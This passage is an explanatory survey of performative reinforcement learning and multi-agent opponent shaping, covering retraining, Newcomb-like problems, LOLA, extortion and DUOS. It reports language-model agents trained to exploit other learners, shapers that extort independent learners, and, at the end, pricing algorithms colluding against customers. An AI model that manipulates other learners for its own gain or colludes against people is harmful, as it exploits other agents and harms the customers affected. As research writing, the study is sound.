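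One example is a forecaster who predicts coin flips, where the forecast affects the coin. In one version, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and heads then comes up with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. If θ = 0.25, both probabilities are 0.75. The forecast is then correct, so retraining on the new flips returns the same model. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0.2 and keeps retraining gets 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, quickly approaching the stable point of 0.25.

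But the stable forecast doesn't have the lowest error. At θ = 1/3 the forecaster predicts 0.83 and heads comes up 77% of the time, so the forecast is overconfident. But its mean squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, because the more extreme forecast makes the coin less random. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and give conditions for minimizing the performative risk directly.

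### Stable and optimal policies

For reinforcement learning, let V(π′, M(π)) be the expected return of policy π′ in the environment that π produces. The *performative value function* is V(π, M(π)), the return of a policy in its own environment. Mandal and colleagues then define two kinds of solution:

- A policy π is **performatively optimal** if no other policy π′ has a higher V(π′, M(π′)).
- A policy π is **performatively stable** if no other policy π′ has a higher V(π′, M(π)).

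The second definition compares policies with the environment held fixed. A company therefore has no external regret if it always deploys a stable policy, and no policy regret if it always deploys an optimal one.

The two can differ even with one state and two actions. Suppose a policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a pays 1/2 − εθ and action b pays 1/2 + εθ. The average reward per step is

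θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ²,

which is highest at θ = 1/4. With ε = 0.2, the rewards are:

| θ | Action a pays | Action b pays | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.300 |

At θ = 1/4, action b gives 0.1 more reward than action a, so a learner that treats this environment as fixed will switch to b entirely. The extra reward for b then disappears, because it depended on the policy sometimes choosing a. The learner ends up at θ = 0, where both actions give the same reward, so it stays there. This is the only stable policy, and its average reward is 0.5 per step, compared with 0.525 at θ = 1/4.

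### Repeated retraining

*Repeated retraining* is the usual way to look for a stable policy. The company deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, works out the best policy for the changed environment, and deploys that. It stops when the new policy is the same as the old one.

Whether this ever happens depends on how strongly the environment responds. Mandal and colleagues describe a policy's behaviour by its *occupancy measure* d, where d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. With γ = 0.9, these numbers add up to 10. Their *sensitivity assumption* is that

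‖r_d − r_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖₂ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖₂ for all occupancy measures d and d′.

In other words, a small change in behaviour can cause only a proportionally small change in the environment. They prove that a stable occupancy measure then always exists. Retraining may still oscillate around it, so they subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖₂² from the return. The penalty favours spreading visits evenly over states and actions, and a larger λ makes each new policy respond less sharply to changes in the environment.

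With S states, retraining on the penalized objective converges if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

If λ is twice this threshold and γ = 0.9, about 31 retrainings are enough to bring the occupancy measure within 0.01 of the stable one.

For 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, the threshold is about 75,900. The penalized problem is to find the feasible occupancy measure closest to r/λ, which is almost zero when λ is this large. With two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards can shift the solution by at most √20/75,900, or about 0.00006, compared with total visits of 10. Retraining therefore converges to a policy that spreads its visits as evenly as it can and practically ignores the rewards.

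A much smaller λ is enough in this case. Because ε_p = 0, the transitions don't respond to the deployed policy, so the set of feasible occupancy measures stays fixed. Projecting two points onto a fixed convex set can't increase the distance between them. Two occupancy measures that were a distance x apart are therefore at most (ε_r/λ)x apart after one retraining, so retraining converges for any λ above 0.01. Mandal and Radanović's theorem, designed for problems with very many states, gives a threshold of about 0.03 for the same case. The figure of 75,900 is so large mostly because its proof has to allow for changing transitions.

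Changing transitions are still difficult to handle. If ε_p is also 0.01, the 2023 threshold rises to about 2 million. In this small case, the later theorem applies only if the transition sensitivity is below about 0.002.

Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the result can be from stable under the objective without the penalty. The bound is of order S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶. In the small case, this is about 316,000, ignoring constants, while no policy can earn more than 10. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as the sensitivity goes to zero, but for most realistic sensitivities the bound is too large to guarantee anything about the reward.

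### Retraining in a grid-world

Mandal and colleagues got more encouraging results in experiments on a simulated grid, where one agent (the leader) steers towards a goal and other agents (the followers) can override its moves by majority vote. The penalty is 0.01 or 0.02 for most cells and 0.5 for hazards, and an agent that intervenes incurs a penalty of 0.05 each time. The followers base their preferences on slightly altered maps, so they don't always agree with the leader about where the hazards are. A parameter β sets how strongly they respond to differences in value. When β is low, a small difference hardly affects their choice, and when it is high, they almost always choose the better option.

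With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge at β = 200, where a small change in the leader's policy can flip the followers' choices. With β = 10, it converged only if λ was large enough, and a larger λ made it converge faster. Useful values of λ were evidently far below the theoretical threshold.

In another test, the leader had to learn about the followers from sample trajectories. These came only from the policy it had just deployed, which may rarely take the actions that would now be best. The theory therefore assumes enough overlap between the deployed policy and the policy that would now be best. In the simulation, more trajectories brought the leader closer to a stable policy.

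These tests measured how much the occupancy measure changed from one retraining to the next. That shows whether retraining converges, but not how much reward the company would give up by keeping the resulting policy.

### When the response takes time

Shops may need weeks to change how they pack their orders. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of gradual response by letting the new environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. If the company keeps the same policy, the environment approaches a limit, and the policy is stable if it is optimal in that limit.

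In their simulations, a follower's policy in each round is a weighted average of its response to the leader's current policy (weight w) and its own previous policy (weight 1 − w). If w = 0.15, the follower has made only 15% of its adjustment after one round and 39% after three. A company that retrains every round therefore fits its policy to an environment that still mostly reflects older policies.

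They compare three methods:

- **Repeated retraining** updates the policy every round.
- **Delayed repeated retraining** keeps each policy for k rounds and trains only on data from the last of them. Like mini-batching, it gives old reactions time to fade.
- **Mixed delayed repeated retraining** also waits k rounds but trains on data from all of them, with more samples from later rounds.

With the settings used in the main experiments, the mixed method waits three rounds and takes 10% more samples each round, so the rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. In theory, its largest batch is then 37% of what the delayed method needs in its last round. This guarantee requires an environment that depends strongly on its previous state, because otherwise the early samples would be too misleading.

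The mixed method settled fastest in the grid-world with w at both 0.5 and 0.15. The comparison averaged 20 trials with 1,000 trajectories per round. Rank and colleagues measured the distance from the average of the last ten occupancy measures in the same run, so this test also gives little information about reward. All three methods are designed to reach a stable policy, and waiting for the environment to finish responding doesn't make that policy optimal.

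### When no single policy is stable

The sensitivity assumption rules out abrupt responses, but these are common wherever someone acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

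Retraining can cycle forever when the environment responds abruptly to the deployed model. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A model trained on the latest outcome predicts 0, then 1, then 0 again, and no prediction is stable. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

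Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by allowing a random mixture of models. In the example, a forecaster could predict the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. This average settles near 1/2, sometimes just above and sometimes just below, so about half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. No fixed prediction would have done better on these outcomes, which makes the mixture stable.

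They prove that a company can get a nearly stable mixture by running any algorithm with low external regret and then choosing at random among the models it produced. The mixture's shortfall from stability is at most the algorithm's average external regret, however the population responds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that under the older, stricter conditions, a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model. But a stable mixture can still perform badly, just as an algorithm with low external regret can.

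### Local and global stability

Mixtures are less powerful in reinforcement learning. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that without limits on how the transitions respond, even a mixture of policies may not be stable in the usual sense, called *global* stability. A mixture can always achieve a weaker property called *local* stability. Both properties compare the mixture with a fixed alternative policy in the environments that the mixture produces. Global stability takes into account the states that the alternative would reach, while local stability considers only how much better its actions would be in the states that the deployed policies already visit.

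A simple version of Mandal's example shows the difference. A robot earns a reward only if it crosses two bridges in a row. Each bridge has a left and a right lane, and only one lane is safe. The safe lane is on the same side of both bridges, and the environment puts it on whichever side makes the deployed policy fail more often.

If y₁ and y₂ are the probabilities that the policy goes left on each bridge, it crosses both with probability y₁y₂ when left is safe and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) when right is safe. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. A policy can therefore guarantee a crossing probability of at most 1/4, which it achieves by going left or right with equal probability on each bridge.

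With an equal mixture of two almost random policies, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right, each side is safe half the time. Changing the choice on one bridge gains nothing, because the new choice is still right only half the time. The mixture is therefore locally stable, apart from an error that shrinks as the leans get smaller. But a policy that always goes left would get across whenever left is safe, which is half the time. The same argument applies to every mixture, since one side must be safe at least half the time.

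But if the robot did always go left, the environment would make the right lane safe and the robot would never get across. Random choice is performatively optimal here even though it isn't globally stable. A large global gap therefore doesn't mean the company could earn more by changing its policy.

For local stability, Mandal uses an algorithm that updates every state separately. After each deployment, it multiplies the probability of action a in state s by exp(ηw(s)Q(s, a)) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here Q(s, a) is the action's estimated return, w(s) measures how often the policy visits the state, and η is a step size. After T deployments, the equal mixture of all the policies has a local gap of at most

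√(S ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)², where A is the number of actions.

This needs no sensitivity assumption, but it can take a very long time. With 10 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible return, only after about 3.5 million deployments. The result also assumes that the environment responds to the policy the company draws for each episode, so it wouldn't cover shops that respond to the lottery itself.

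For global stability, Mandal assumes that all transition functions stay close to a reference function. For every state and action, the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities under the two functions must sum to at most ε_P. The environment's response can be arbitrarily abrupt within that range. A similar algorithm then reduces the global gap only to a floor of γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this floor is 9 out of a possible 10. The guarantee is therefore very weak even though no transition probability differs from its reference value by more than half a percentage point. It is unclear how much of the floor is real:

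- For every algorithm limited to about 8,000 trajectories, some problem with 20 actions leaves an expected gap of at least 0.011.
- With unlimited data, a version of the bridge example rules out gaps below about 0.00005.

Some error is unavoidable, then, but the proofs leave a wide range for its size.

### Followers, predictors and cautious cars

Economists have long studied a similar problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. If the environment is the follower, a performatively optimal policy is the leader's best commitment. A stable policy is a Nash equilibrium, where each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. Mandal and colleagues note that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in games with many states, which helps explain why their work aims for stability.

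Performative reinforcement learning doesn't require the follower to have a goal or to pursue it well. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that this matters for self-driving cars, because most people don't reason carefully about rare events such as crashes and have only a rough idea of how the cars behave. But a game-theoretic model can be used to advise everyone involved, while theirs covers only one agent.

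Suppose a company tests its cars by choosing at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they behave the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving gives better results. The company then makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers know this, they start to cut in front of the company's cars, journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test couldn't measure this reaction because it measured the effect of careful actions only when other drivers didn't know the cars would be careful.

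Bell and colleagues call such environments *Newcomblike*, after a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. In their reinforcement learning version, an agent takes only the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 5 + 10p. For any fixed p, taking both pays 5 more, but the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take only the opaque box.

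Standard algorithms such as Q-learning can't settle on that policy, because they estimate a value for each action and move towards the action with the higher value. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and its policy converges, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best one given the policy. This is essentially performative stability. The only ratifiable policy here takes both boxes and earns 5 instead of 10. The agent's estimates are accurate for its current policy, but they don't account for how the environment would respond if the policy changed.

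Sometimes the agent can't converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, you choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find you. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An *ε-greedy* agent, which takes its favourite action except for occasional random trials, never mixes evenly and so keeps changing its favourite. *Softmax* agents, which favour actions with higher estimated value but still sometimes choose others, learned the right mixture in a variant of this problem if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions on which softmax agents that slowly reduce their randomness almost surely never converge.

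An environment can respond to how an agent learns as well as to its current policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that contain a copy of the agent and can train that copy on events that never happened. One of them computes what the agent would do now if all its past rewards had been zero. Two agents with the same current policy can get different results in this environment if they learn in different ways.

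### Searching for the optimal policy

To find the optimal policy, a learner has to compare policies in the environments they produce. In the one-state example, suppose θ is 0.1. Action a gives a reward of 0.48 and action b gives 0.52, so retraining lowers θ. But if the company tries θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.15 and lets the environment respond to each, it gets average rewards of 0.509 and 0.521, so it will raise θ. If it keeps making such comparisons, it will approach the optimum of 1/4.

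Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm for environments with many states. The algorithm changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then measures the reward each version earns in the environment that responds to it. It repeats this for many directions and uses the differences in reward to estimate how to improve the policy. In this method, λ multiplies a bonus for randomness in the policy instead of a penalty on uneven visits. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm reaches an approximately optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and λ is large enough.

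This last condition is demanding too. In an example with 10 states, two actions, γ = 0.9, fixed transitions and rewards that respond linearly to the policy with a sensitivity of 0.01, λ has to be at least about 570, even if every policy visits all states equally. A policy that chooses its actions evenly at random then gets a bonus of nearly 400 per step, while the reward is at most 1. The theorem therefore guarantees a policy that is optimal for an objective that almost entirely rewards randomness. In the one simulation reported, with λ = 0.5, the algorithm earned more than repeated retraining both with and without the bonus, so it may well be useful where the theorem doesn't apply.

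The number of policies to evaluate is of order 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is now the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many evaluations. For a delivery company, each evaluation means deploying a policy in a real town and waiting for the shops to respond. If they respond as slowly as the follower with w = 0.15, they need 19 rounds to complete 95% of their adjustment to each trial policy.

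## Other agents that learn at the same time

Shops that split their orders react the same way whenever the robot returns to an old policy, but a rival courier that retrains every week may react differently.

### One agent's view of a game

A *Markov game* extends the MDP to n agents. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function p(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) that depends on all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. None of these changes with time.

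Agent i controls only its own action aᵢ. Let a₋ᵢ stand for the other agents' actions and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that their policies produce those actions. As with the robot and its rival, agent i faces the average over these actions:

pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) p(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over all a₋ᵢ.

If the others switch to π′₋ᵢ, this function changes by

Σ [π′₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) − π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)] p(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

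So agent i's environment changes whenever the others' policies do, unless the effects of those changes cancel out or the others' actions have no effect in that state. In the narrow lane, for example, if the rival is there one more day in every ten, the robot's on-time probability falls by 0.045.

Single-agent methods are enough if the other agents all keep fixed policies, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. A fixed policy can still react to what the agent does. Tit-for-tat, for example, always follows the same rule, so an agent that includes the last round in its state faces a stationary environment.

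### Opponents that switch and opponents that learn

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an opponent by a function τ that turns the history it has observed into its current policy. They then sort opponents by how fast that policy can change:

- **No adaptation:** τ gives the same policy for every history.
- **Slow adaptation:** the policy changes by less than some small amount from one round to the next.
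- **Drastic adaptation:** there is no such limit.

These classes don't distinguish exogenous from agent-induced change. Suppose the rival uses the lane only in December, when it has a seasonal contract. Its τ depends only on the date, so the change is exogenous. If the rival instead learns from experience that the lane is faster when the robot isn't there, its τ depends on the robot's past actions, so the change is agent-induced. If the robot had kept to the main road all year, the seasonal rival would still have appeared in December, but the learning rival might have been using the lane since spring.

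The two kinds of change can also happen together. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on a communication task for 40,000 episodes and changed the reward function at episode 20,000. That change was exogenous, but the agents were also adapting to each other throughout. The detector used only the team's returns. On average over three runs, it raised about 11 false alarms before the change and took about 250 episodes to detect it, while a simpler version took about 100 episodes but raised nearly 300 false alarms. The task had been fixed until the change, so the false alarms came from noise or from the agents' own learning. An alarm based on returns alone therefore doesn't show which kind of change has happened.

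### Two learners chasing each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, player 1's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and player 2's is the negative of that. The only equilibrium is p = q = 0.5.

Suppose both are *independent learners*, meaning that each treats the other as part of a fixed environment. In every round, each player takes a small step in the direction that would raise its own reward if the other stood still. With a step size of 0.05, the updates are

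p ← p + 0.1(2q − 1) and q ← q − 0.1(2p − 1).

If player 1 starts with a slight preference for heads, the probabilities develop like this:

| Round | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Player 2 moves towards tails to avoid matching. Player 1 follows it towards tails, so player 2 moves back towards heads, and the cycle continues. After 32 rounds they have completed about one cycle and are nearly twice as far from the equilibrium as when they started. With a step size of 0.005, each cycle takes them only about 6% further out, but they still don't converge.

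Each player's difficulty comes largely from its own learning. If player 1 had started at 0.5 and stayed there, player 2 would have had no reason to move. If player 1 had stayed at 0.6, player 2 would have moved steadily toward always showing tails and reached it after 25 rounds.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested independent learners that could also base their actions on the previous round. None of 50 training runs ended at the equilibrium.

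In other games, independent learners converge to a bad outcome. In Foerster and colleagues' version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, so they had almost always learned to defect.

### Five ways to respond

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning methods into five categories and illustrate each one with the same dilemma. The categories differ in whether a method follows the opponent's changes or tries to influence them.

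- **Ignore.** The agent assumes that the opponent never changes. *Fictitious play*, for example, counts the opponent's past actions and plays the best response to their average. This works if the opponent defects at random three times in four, but fails if it later switches to tit-for-tat. The method neither follows the change nor influences it.
- **Forget.** The agent keeps updating on recent data. WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast") learns quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning, which is meant to help two copies settle down together. It loses its convergence guarantee against other kinds of opponent. These are tracking methods, which follow the change.
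- **Respond to target opponents.** The agent prepares for a known class of opponents. It might assume that the opponent switches at random between three known strategies, and work out which one is in use. It then follows the switches, but does badly if the opponent adopts a fourth strategy. Another method, Minimax-Q, assumes that the opponent always tries to minimize the agent's reward, so it guards against the opponent instead of following it.
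- **Learn opponent models.** The agent starts without a list of strategies and builds a model of each one it meets. If the opponent returns to an old strategy, some of these methods can reuse the old model. They still mostly follow changes, because they don't consider that the opponent may be reasoning about them.
- **Theory of mind.** The agent models an opponent that is modelling the agent. If the opponent expects the agent to choose from some basic strategies, the agent can predict the opponent's best response to those and play the best response to that. This anticipates the opponent's choice but doesn't necessarily change how it learns.

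An agent with a good model of its opponent can influence the opponent's next move. For example, once it has recognized tit-for-tat, it can predict that cooperating in this round will bring cooperation in the next. But the agent still treats the opponent's rule as fixed. Even in the theory-of-mind category, the survey lists five of the seven entries as designed for opponents that don't adapt. Changing what the opponent learns is not the goal of any of the five categories.

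### Training with access to everyone's actions

One common remedy lets each agent see all the agents' actions during training, so that its value estimates can depend on the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) as well as the state. The robot would learn separate on-time rates for when the lane is clear (95%) and when the rival is there (50%). Neither rate changes when the rival starts using the lane more often, so the robot can keep its old data.

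This removes the nonstationarity from the immediate outcome but not from long-term value, which also depends on what the rival will do later. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) point out that agents trained this way still assume that the others will keep their current policies. That assumption is false while the others are learning, and it leaves out the agent's own influence on them.

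Access to everyone's actions is also often unrealistic. For example, two competing couriers are unlikely to share their logs. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that fully centralized training usually takes too many resources, and is impossible when different developers have to build the agents separately.

### Shaping the opponent's next step

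*Opponent shaping* means choosing behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with an algorithm called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An independent learner updates θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent updates it to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Here Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the opponent's next learning step, and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂.

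For a small step, this objective is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. LOLA differentiates Δθ₂ with respect to θ₁ and treats the factor ∇₂V₁ as fixed, which gives the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂, where δ is the agent's own step size.

The first term is the ordinary learning gradient. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the opponent's policy would affect the agent's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the opponent learns. The second term therefore pushes the agent towards behaviour that leads the opponent to learn in ways that increase the agent's return.

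In matching pennies, the extra term for player 1 is −8δη(2p − 1), which always pushes p towards 0.5. Leaning towards heads may increase player 1's reward now, but it also teaches the opponent to lean towards tails. If both players use LOLA with δ = η = 0.05 and start where the independent learners did, they spiral inwards. After 32 rounds, their distance from the equilibrium has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.05, whereas the independent learners' distance rose to 0.19.

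Foerster and colleagues found the same stabilizing effect with players that remember the last round. LOLA players reached the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases. The results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with exact gradients, were:

| Pairing | First player's reward per round | Second player's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner and independent learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and independent learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
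| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA players usually learned something like tit-for-tat. A version that assumed its opponent was using LOLA earned only −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, so the added assumption brought no gain in this game.

However, the exact version of LOLA needs the opponent's parameters and returns. In a grid game where agents pick up coins, LOLA players took coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate each other's policies from observed actions, this fell to about 60%.

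LOLA's assumption about its opponent is also wrong when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, SOS, which combines LOLA with a more stable method that has strong convergence guarantees.

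### Influencing where learning ends up

LOLA considers only the opponent's next step, but an opponent may need many steps to change its habits. Kim and colleagues model the whole process as an *active Markov game*. This is a Markov game with an update rule for each agent:

θᵢ at time t + 1 follows Uᵢ(· | θᵢ,t, τᵢ,t), where τᵢ,t is what agent i has just experienced: the state, everyone's actions, its own reward and the next state.

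Every agent's actions are part of the others' experience, so every agent can affect what the others learn. For each agent, the other agents' parameters are hidden variables that it can influence.

In the long run, the agents may settle on fixed policies or keep cycling through a set of them. Kim and colleagues have each agent maximize its average reward over this long-run behavior. An *active equilibrium* is a choice of starting parameters and an update rule for each agent such that no agent can raise its long-run average reward by changing only its own. A Nash equilibrium in fixed policies is a special case.

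The average matters because influencing an opponent can reduce the agent's reward at first. Suppose an agent and its opponent want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. The agent earns 2 per round if both go to its favourite, 1 if both go to the opponent's favourite, and 0 if they go to different ones. The opponent will switch after the agent has gone to its own favourite for n rounds. An agent with discount factor γ should hold out only if 2γⁿ > 1, which means at most 6 rounds with γ = 0.9 and at most 68 with γ = 0.99. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should hold out however large n is.

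Kim and colleagues' algorithm, FURTHER, learned to hold out in a game like this against a Q-learning opponent. A similar method that modelled the opponent's learning but discounted future rewards often gave in. In simulated sumo wrestling between two four-legged robots, FURTHER won 60.6% of its matches against that method and 63.9% against one that ignored the opponent's learning.

*Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (2022) presents active equilibrium as preferable to Nash equilibrium for agents that learn. But an objective based only on long-run results ignores how long the agents take to reach them. FURTHER also assumes that the long-run result doesn't depend on where the agents start, which requires that every policy can eventually lead to every other. This assumption fails if, for example, a rival courier goes bankrupt while the robot is holding out.

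### How extortion turns into cooperation

Researchers did not at first understand why selfish shaping leads to cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the best strategy against an independent learner is *extortion*, in which the agent rewards cooperation just enough to make the other player cooperate and keeps most of the gain. When two agents that have learned to extort play each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more. If agents train with both kinds of partner, the independent learners keep them from settling into mutual defection, while the other shapers prevent them from settling into extortion.

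In one set of experiments, groups that mixed independent learners with learning-aware agents learned to cooperate. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting, because no agent in them could observe how its behaviour affected an independent learner.

When Meulemans and colleagues let LOLA look a few learning steps ahead, two LOLA players cooperated, but with many steps they tried to extort each other and earned little. This happens because the opponent each player simulates starts as a copy of the real one but no longer resembles it after many simulated learning steps.

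In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without building in a model of how opponents learn. They trained sequence models, which choose each action based on the whole record of an episode, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. The opponent was another learning agent in half the episodes and a randomly chosen fixed strategy, defined by five probabilities of cooperating, in the other half. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to learn to work it out during the episode.

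That ability made them adapt quickly, which left them open to extortion. The researchers froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Cooperation disappeared if the agents never played against the fixed strategies, or if they were told in advance whom they were playing. In both cases they had no need to learn to adapt within an episode.

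Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a program to discover the learning rule. Their system, DUOS, adjusts its policy after each 20-round match using only its own experience and payoffs. They trained the rule to maximize reward over a "lifetime" of matches. Of this training, 40% was against copies of DUOS, 40% against independent learners, and 20% against players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect.

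By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma against DUOS, an independent learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When the lifetimes were replayed with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the independent learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Its earlier cooperation had depended on the sequence of policies DUOS used, not just the last one. Against copies of itself, DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

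DUOS had the highest average score among the methods that played all five games in the tournament, at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The runner-up scored 0.71. DUOS was less successful in the coin game, where its rule came out almost identical to ordinary independent learning, probably because it could only rescale the usual learning step.

### Shaping as exploitation

An agent that can shape how others learn can also exploit them. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model to play the prisoner's dilemma. When both learned independently, they defected and earned 1.00 each per round. The researchers then trained one copy as a shaper, which updated its weights only after five 20-round episodes, while its opponent updated after each episode. The shaper's training reward therefore included the effects of its play on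 the opponent's learning. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and the opponent 0.10. Giving an agent a summary of past play without this training didn't have the same effect.

Shaping can also help the other agent in many games. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt the stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. Two independent learners averaged 1.30 each, but when a shaper replaced one of them, both agents earned 3.96. Foerster and colleagues' independent learner also did better against LOLA than against another independent learner. In both cases, though, the shaper gained from the other agent's success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues wanted a shaper that brought about mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, they had to change the payoffs so that mutual cooperation was the shaper's best outcome.

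Another reply is that exploitation disappears once every agent can shape the others' learning. Work by Meulemans and colleagues and by Weis and colleagues supports this for agents trained in a suitable mixture, but it is weaker evidence about agents from different developers. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, DUOS and two other shapers played chicken, a game in which two players drive at each other and the one who swerves loses. They mostly crashed because neither side would yield.

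Training can also make agents harder to exploit. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained opponents to beat DUOS and then trained DUOS against them, which cut its exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for language models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning turned every model they tested from fairly cooperative to greedy. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that they didn't retrain, was so cooperative that the greedy models could exploit it.

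Their remedy, *Advantage Alignment*, changes how strongly each action is reinforced. Let A¹ₜ be agent 1's *advantage* at time t, meaning how much better its result was than expected, and A²ₜ the same for agent 2. Agent 1 then weights its action by

A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ, summed over earlier times k < t, where β sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, and βγ = 0.5. If agent 1 has been doing well, with a sum of 2, the weight is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2 and the action becomes more likely. If the sum is −2, the weight is −4 and the action becomes less likely. Agent 1 therefore learns to be generous only when it has been doing well. Across three games, models trained this way earned more in total than greedy ones, and greedy learners couldn't exploit them. Training requires access to the other agent's rewards, but running the finished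 model doesn't.

Shaping need not be exploitative, but a self-interested shaper can seriously harm an independent learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Nothing in its method protects the learner, because the learner treats the shaper as a fixed environment and adapts to whatever the shaper rewards.

### Pricing algorithms

Sellers face a similar dilemma. They all earn more if prices stay high, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the others. If their pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together, this cooperation among sellers would be collusion against their customers.

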